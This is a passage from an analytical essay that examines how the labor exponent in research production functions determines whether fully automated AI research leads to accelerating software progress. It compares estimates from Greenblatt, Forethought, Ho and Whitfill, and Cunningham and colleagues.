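Kwa finds it less implausible. He guesses that developers with infinite compute would need days or weeks to build superintelligence, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, and might then find algorithms in months that would otherwise take billions of years. The speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times is compatible with a ceiling. With equal weights, maximum speed-ups of 100 and 1,000 correspond to ρ of about −0.15 and −0.1.

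Their exchange is about unlimited compute, but the relevant case for automation is unlimited labor. A CES function with a negative ρ caps research input in both cases, but the caps differ unless the weights are equal. At ρ = −0.15 and a labor weight of 0.235, infinite compute would raise research input more than 15,000-fold, while infinite labor would raise it only 6-fold. Someone could therefore find the first cap unnecessary and still think the second is about right.

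The choice of function matters more in the AI Futures Model than in Kwa's because the AI Futures Model lets AI eventually do all the coding. The AI Futures Project models the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as a curve that levels off above 100%, on the view that no important coding task will need people forever. Once coding no longer needs people, coding labor can grow far faster than compute. In its December 2025 description of the model, the project notes that further automation of coding then matters less and less because experiment compute is scarce.

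In this model, the AI Futures Project treats research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, as a separate factor that multiplies the value of the experiments. Scarce compute therefore doesn't limit everything that better AI contributes, and in the fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate. Davidson's ceiling, however, applies to all cognitive labor, however intelligent. The same ρ thus constrains progress much more tightly in his version than in the AI Futures Model, and a reader has to decide whether better judgment counts as more labor before using an estimate from one in the other.

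The AI Futures Model also leaves out one of Davidson's main considerations, that laboratories with abundant labor would turn to research that needs less compute. Lifland cites this omission as one reason for raising his estimate of the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding from 26%, which the model gives with his settings, to 30%.

### Whether spending shares have stayed constant

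Under Cobb-Douglas, a cost-minimizing lab should spend a constant share of its research budget on labor. Under a CES function, the ratio of labor spending to compute spending is proportional to (L/C)^ρ. Compute per researcher has been rising, so labor's share should have risen if labor and compute are complements (ρ < 0) and fallen if they are substitutes (ρ > 0).

Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI are 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff. If the labor share started at one-third, three years of growth at these rates would raise it to 46% at ρ = −0.4 and lower it to 18% at σ = 2.58. Under Cobb-Douglas it would stay at 33%, which requires the price of compute to fall by about 36% a year relative to researchers' pay.

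Whitfill and Wu assembled the longest series and interpret it as showing a falling wage share. Their raw-compute estimate implies that if researchers became ten times as expensive relative to compute, the ratio of compute spending to wages would rise about 38-fold, which would reduce a 90% labor share to 19%. Taken at face value, this is incompatible with a constant α. But the series is based on what companies spent on training published models, scaled by a constant, so the apparent fall could reflect more expensive final training runs even if the division of the research budget never changed.

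Company accounts cover too little time to settle whether the exponent stays fixed. For OpenAI in 2024 alone, labor's share ranges from 13% to 64%, depending on how stock pay and research compute are treated. That range is wider than the change that three years of drift would produce under any of these assumptions. Comparing shares over time requires using the same definitions every year, and no laboratory has published a series that does so.

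Spending appears to be shifting toward compute, based on the most recent figures. Anthropic's estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, so the share spent on staff fell unless staff costs rose at least as fast.

Labor's share of research spending can hold steady while the share paid to people falls, because some compute runs AI systems that do research. Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on experiments one year. The next year it spends $40 million on researchers, $40 million on running AI researchers and $120 million on experiments. Wages have dropped from 40% of the budget to 20%, but labor's share is still 40%, as Cobb-Douglas predicts. If all compute were counted as experiments, α would seem to have halved.

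Even a real change in labor's share isn't enough to estimate ρ. If a laboratory adopts methods that need larger experiments, it will spend more on compute at any given prices, because α₀ has changed. Chip shortages and the cost of fast hiring also change the share temporarily. To separate these causes, an analyst would need several years of budgets that divide compute among experiments, final training runs and AI researchers, along with the prices the laboratory paid for each.

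## How the exponent affects whether software progress accelerates

Once AI systems do the research, better software supplies more research labor, which improves the software again. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that full automation isn't enough, because each round of improvement could take longer than the last, either because ideas get harder to find or because the extra labor is short of another input. With a fixed stock of chips, that input is experiment compute, and the labor exponent, α, determines how much the shortage slows progress.

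### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI has automated all research, and software that is twice as good gives a laboratory twice as much AI labor on the same chips. Labor, L, is then proportional to software, S. With experiment compute fixed, research input is proportional to S^α. Putting this into Jones's law of motion, g_S = a · R^λ · S^(−β), gives

g_S proportional to S^(αλ − β).

The growth rate rises as software improves if αλ is greater than β, so progress accelerates only if

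r = αλ/β > 1.

At exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. Below 1, it keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−αλ). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last if α is ½ and 3.5% more if α is ⅓. Progress accelerates if α is above β/λ, which is about 0.42 with these values.

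### Why α counts twice

Applying this condition requires a value for λ/β, which modelers usually infer from past growth. If software has grown at a steady rate, λ/β equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input. But research input is itself an average of labor and compute, weighted by α. Substituting that average gives

r = α · g_S / (α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C).

The numerator includes α because only labor will grow in future. The α in the denominator affects the estimate of how much research input grew in the past. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than its staff, so a higher α implies slower past growth in research input. The same software progress then came from less research, so the returns to research are higher. A higher α therefore raises r through both the numerator and the denominator.

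The table uses Ho and Whitfill's continuous growth rates of 1.1 a year for software, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute.

| α | Past growth of research input | λ/β | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Most of the difference between rows comes from the numerator. Between α = ⅓ and α = 0.6, λ/β rises by only 12%, but r doubles. Setting r to 1 and solving for α gives the crossing value:

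α = g_C / (g_C + g_S − g_L).

With these rates, the threshold α for software progress to accelerate is 1.3/1.55, or 0.84. Even the 0.78 implied by the unadjusted median of the AI 2027 Slack poll is too low. If software had grown no faster than staff, no α below 1 would be high enough.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that with α = ⅓, all their estimates of the returns fall below 1. Some of these estimates are based on counts of published papers, and their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were above 1 before Ho and Whitfill divided them by three. Dividing by three is right if the number of papers tracks research input as a whole. If it tracks only labor, the estimates should be divided by about four at OpenAI's growth rates, as for other labor-only models.

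They don't treat this as a refutation of accelerating progress, because the data have serious gaps. The staff and compute figures cover OpenAI alone, but OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower input growth and raise r. For r to reach 1 at α = ⅓, research input must have grown by only 44% a year, but the OpenAI figures imply that it more than tripled. At α = ½, the required growth is 73%. Outside research could explain part of this difference, although ideas from outside the large laboratories may be less useful if nobody knows whether they work at frontier scale.

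Ho and Whitfill also doubt whether models should focus on the number of AI researchers. Infinite copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to research, while a modest gain in intelligence might contribute as much as many extra copies. Counting gains in intelligence as labor could raise r. But if research output is also measured as intelligence, it has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

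The growth rate of software is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimates vary partly because some cover only pretraining (the main training run on large amounts of text), while others cover every stage of development. The next table shows what each estimate implies if OpenAI's input growth is unchanged.

| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | α at which r = 1 |
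|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | None below 1 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.95 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 0.84 |
| All stages | 3.5-fold | 0.76 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 0.47 |

If the 10-fold estimate is right, equal weights on labor and compute are enough for software progress to accelerate. However, the formula for r assumes steady growth. A recent jump in software progress might come from research input that staff and chip counts miss, such as work by AI systems, in which case the formula would overestimate r.

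### Greenblatt's estimate and its correction

Greenblatt estimated that each year software efficiency improves 3- to 4-fold, compute grows 4-fold, and labor grows 1.6-fold after his discount for parallel work. His exponents are 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for compute.

He first tried to find out what doubling labor would do by fitting a constant to one year's growth:

3.5 = constant × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6.

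Multiplying the constant, 1.52, by 2^0.6 for a doubling of labor gives 2.3. Since this is more than 2, he concluded that his best guesses leaned toward a software-only singularity, which he gave a probability of about 50%.

A commenter noticed that this constant depends on the length of the period. Over six months, the same trends amount to a 1.87-fold improvement in software, twice the compute and 1.26 times the labor. The constant is then 1.23, and doubling labor gives 1.87, which is less than 2, so the trends fail the test they passed with yearly figures. The choice to double labor is also arbitrary. With yearly figures, ten times the labor gives 6.0, well short of 10.

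Dividing one growth rate by another avoids the problem, because switching from years to months changes both by the same factor. The commenter therefore divided software growth by input growth to get λ/β, then multiplied by α to get r. Greenblatt's continuous annual growth rates are 1.25 for software, 0.47 for labor and 1.39 for compute. At α = 0.6, research input grows at 0.84, so λ/β is 1.50 and r is 0.90. If software improves 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, r is 0.99. Greenblatt accepted the correction, though he wasn't confident he could verify it.

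With 3.5-fold software growth, r reaches 1 at α = 0.64, only slightly above Greenblatt's value. His value depends on his guess that having a tenth of the compute would slow progress 2.5-fold. If the slowdown were threefold, r would fall to 0.72, while a 2.25-fold slowdown would raise α to 0.65 and put r just above 1.

At the same α of 0.6, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates give 0.64, compared with 0.90 from Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's lower rate for research input accounts for slightly more than half of the difference, and his higher rate for software accounts for the rest.

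### From better software to more labor

These calculations assume that doubling the software's training efficiency doubles the labor it supplies. But a laboratory can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, and that model's labor could be worth more than twice as much.

If a 1% gain in training efficiency raises AI labor by k%, r becomes k times as large. Greenblatt initially guessed that k was about 1.1, which raises his corrected r from 0.90 to 0.99. After reading a comment by Davidson, he thought 2 was more likely, which raises r to 1.80 and lowers the crossing value of α from 0.64 to 0.40. At Ho and Whitfill's rates, k = 2 lowers the crossing value from 0.84 to 0.49. The conversion from efficiency to labor therefore matters as much as the dispute over whether α is ⅓ or 0.6.

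Part of that increase may come from mixing units. Davidson's factor of 2 compares better software with a larger number of AI copies, while Greenblatt measures labor by speed and treats a doubling of staff as a 1.6-fold increase in labor. On his scale, two doublings in the number of copies are worth about 1.4 doublings of speed. With k = 1.4, r is 1.26 and the crossing value is 0.52. Greenblatt's estimate of α would still be above that value, but Ho and Whitfill's would not.

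### Forethought's estimate of 1.2

Forethought also puts r above 1, with a median of 1.2, but doesn't calculate this figure from α. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that software for computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and adjusts that estimate in steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Higher training efficiency also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
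| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI automates research | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is a factor of 2, the same as Greenblatt's revised k. Forethought chose it as a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The increase for fine-tuning and similar methods is a judgment not based on data.

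The two reductions for compute take the place of an explicit α. Forethought makes the first small because frontier models grew along with compute, so the number of experiments at frontier scale never increased. For the second, it compares two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress toward a fixed level of performance, found 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to easy improvements that researchers found each time they got larger hardware, and multiplies r by 9/16.

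In the last step, Forethought assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which are about ten orders of magnitude away. It expects software to have covered three of those ten by 2030, and therefore reduces r by 30%.

Without Forethought's two upward adjustments, its reductions for compute would lower its starting estimate to 0.59, close to the 0.51 that Ho and Whitfill's rates give at α = ½. Forethought's higher result therefore comes mainly from counting capability gains as extra labor. Applying its two upward adjustments and its final reduction to the 0.51 gives an r of about 1.0.

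Forethought says that its medians correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = αλ/β = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. But Forethought has no separate measurement of β, and 0.25 is just the value implied by αλ = 0.3 and r = 1.2.

### Changing α after fitting the model

Changing α also changes the estimate of β, because the modeler inferred β by comparing past software progress with the growth of research input, and the estimate of that growth depends on α. Without re-estimating β, which was 0.25 under the old α, Forethought's r = αλ/β would be 0.8 at α = ⅓ and 1.44 at α = 0.6.

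The table below uses Ho and Whitfill's rates to show the size of the effect. The middle column holds λ/β at 1.02, its value when α is ½. In the last column, λ/β is fitted to past growth separately for each α.

| α | r with β left unchanged | r with β refitted |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.29 |

Leaving β unchanged would put the crossing value at 0.98 instead of 0.84. If labor and compute had grown at the same rate, the columns would be identical. If labor had grown faster than compute, refitting β would weaken the effect of a higher α instead of strengthening it.

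Forethought's simulations draw r directly from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so a different α changes the implied β but has no effect on whether progress accelerates. At α = ⅓, for example, an r of 1.2 implies a β of 0.17.

Letting r depend on α would change one of Forethought's main results, its probability that progress accelerates after full automation. Forethought puts this at about 60%, because 58% of its range for r lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. If the range kept the same width, the probability would be 40% with a median r of 0.8 and 67% with a median of 1.44.

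All these figures assume α stays constant. If α fell from ½ to 0.20, as it does under a CES function with ρ = −0.2 and 900 times the labor, Forethought's λ and β would give an r of about 0.5.

### How much it matters which side of 1

The threshold separates very different long-run outcomes, but progress just below it can still be fast. Full automation first speeds up research, and r determines how that speed changes afterward. The next table starts from Forethought's median speed-up of 8, which cuts software's doubling time from three months to about 11 days. It holds αλ at 0.3 and assumes no limit on how good software can become.

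| r | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 0.51 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 |

A laboratory with an r of 0.9 would make three-quarters as much progress in that year as one with an r of 1. At Ho and Whitfill's 0.32, most of the initial speed-up would disappear within months. In practice, a lower α would also make the initial speed-up smaller, so the differences between high and low exponents would be larger than the table shows.

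At an r of 1.2, the same formula gives infinite software after about 11 months. Forethought avoids this by making r fall toward zero as software approaches its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 one-sixth of the way to the ceiling. Forethought's median for the full distance is 11 years of AI progress at recent rates, so acceleration would end after a little under two years' worth of progress, and growth would then slow. If r started at 1.44, acceleration would last for almost a third of the distance. A higher α therefore makes acceleration more likely and longer-lasting.

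### When better AI pays for more compute

A low α implies a high exponent on compute, which limits progress only while compute is fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

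Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI. In their version, higher output pays for more chips, both to run experiments and to run AI researchers. Suppose that software 1% better raises output by y%, and that investment in chips rises in proportion to output. If AI does all the research labor, and if the separate gains from larger training runs and more data are left aside, their condition for acceleration reduces to

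(α + y) · λ/β > 1.

The extra term, y, can make up for a low α. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, y would have to exceed 0.71 at α = ⅓, 0.48 at α = ½ and 0.34 at α = 0.6. With Forethought's λ/β of 2.4, y would have to exceed only 0.08 at α = ⅓.

"Output" can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. For GDP, there is little sign yet of a large y. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. For a single AI company, the loop already operates, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

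Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. The simulation's result is compatible with Ho and Whitfill's conclusion because six years is long enough to build many more chips. Progress at a laboratory with an r of 0.32 could slow during the first months after automation and speed up again as new hardware arrived.

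### What current evidence implies

Cunningham and colleagues also test whether AI's contribution to research is already strong enough for acceleration without more compute or staff. Their condition multiplies three quantities, which have to come to more than 1:

- the returns to research when all inputs grow together, λ/β;
- the rise in research input from a more capable model;
- the rise in capability from better algorithms.

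To estimate λ/β, they set each input's exponent equal to its share of research spending, but they don't know the shares. They cite one estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, which would be close to Ho and Whitfill's α. The shares don't affect their result, because they assume that staff and experiment compute grow equally fast. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency grows at that same rate, tripling every year, so λ/β is 1.

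They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. From this they calculate that progress accelerates if each additional point raises research input by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

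Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has averaged about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity wasn't clearly above zero. The estimate assumes that productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's engineers report, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high.

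Although α cancels out of λ/β, it affects this comparison. With experiment compute fixed, making people four times as productive multiplies research input by only 4^α. The gain per point is then about 4% at α = ½ and 3% at α = ⅓. Cunningham and colleagues also note, in general terms, that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks. The evidence therefore falls further short of the 15% threshold than the 9% figure suggests.

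There is also a proposed way to calculate the gain from spending on inference compute for AI researchers. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that figure by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on research input. To reach the threshold, inference would need about 51% of the budget if the figure is 30%, and 103%, which is impossible, if it is 15%.

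Once AI does all the research labor, inference's share of spending equals labor's share, α. The crossing value of α would therefore be about 0.51 in the favorable case, and no α would be high enough in the unfavorable case. In Greenblatt's terms, a 1% improvement in algorithms is equivalent to 1% to 2% more AI labor, nearly the same range as that between his first and second guesses for k. But the estimates behind this range date from 2023 and combine two studies that used different tasks and models.

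The gain per point is also unlikely to stay at its recent average. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Inference's share of research compute is growing quickly, at least at OpenAI, which increases the effect of each gain in capability. They conclude that progress isn't currently sustaining its own acceleration but could begin to soon.

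In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They don't think any possible bottleneck, including a shortage of experiments, is supported well enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
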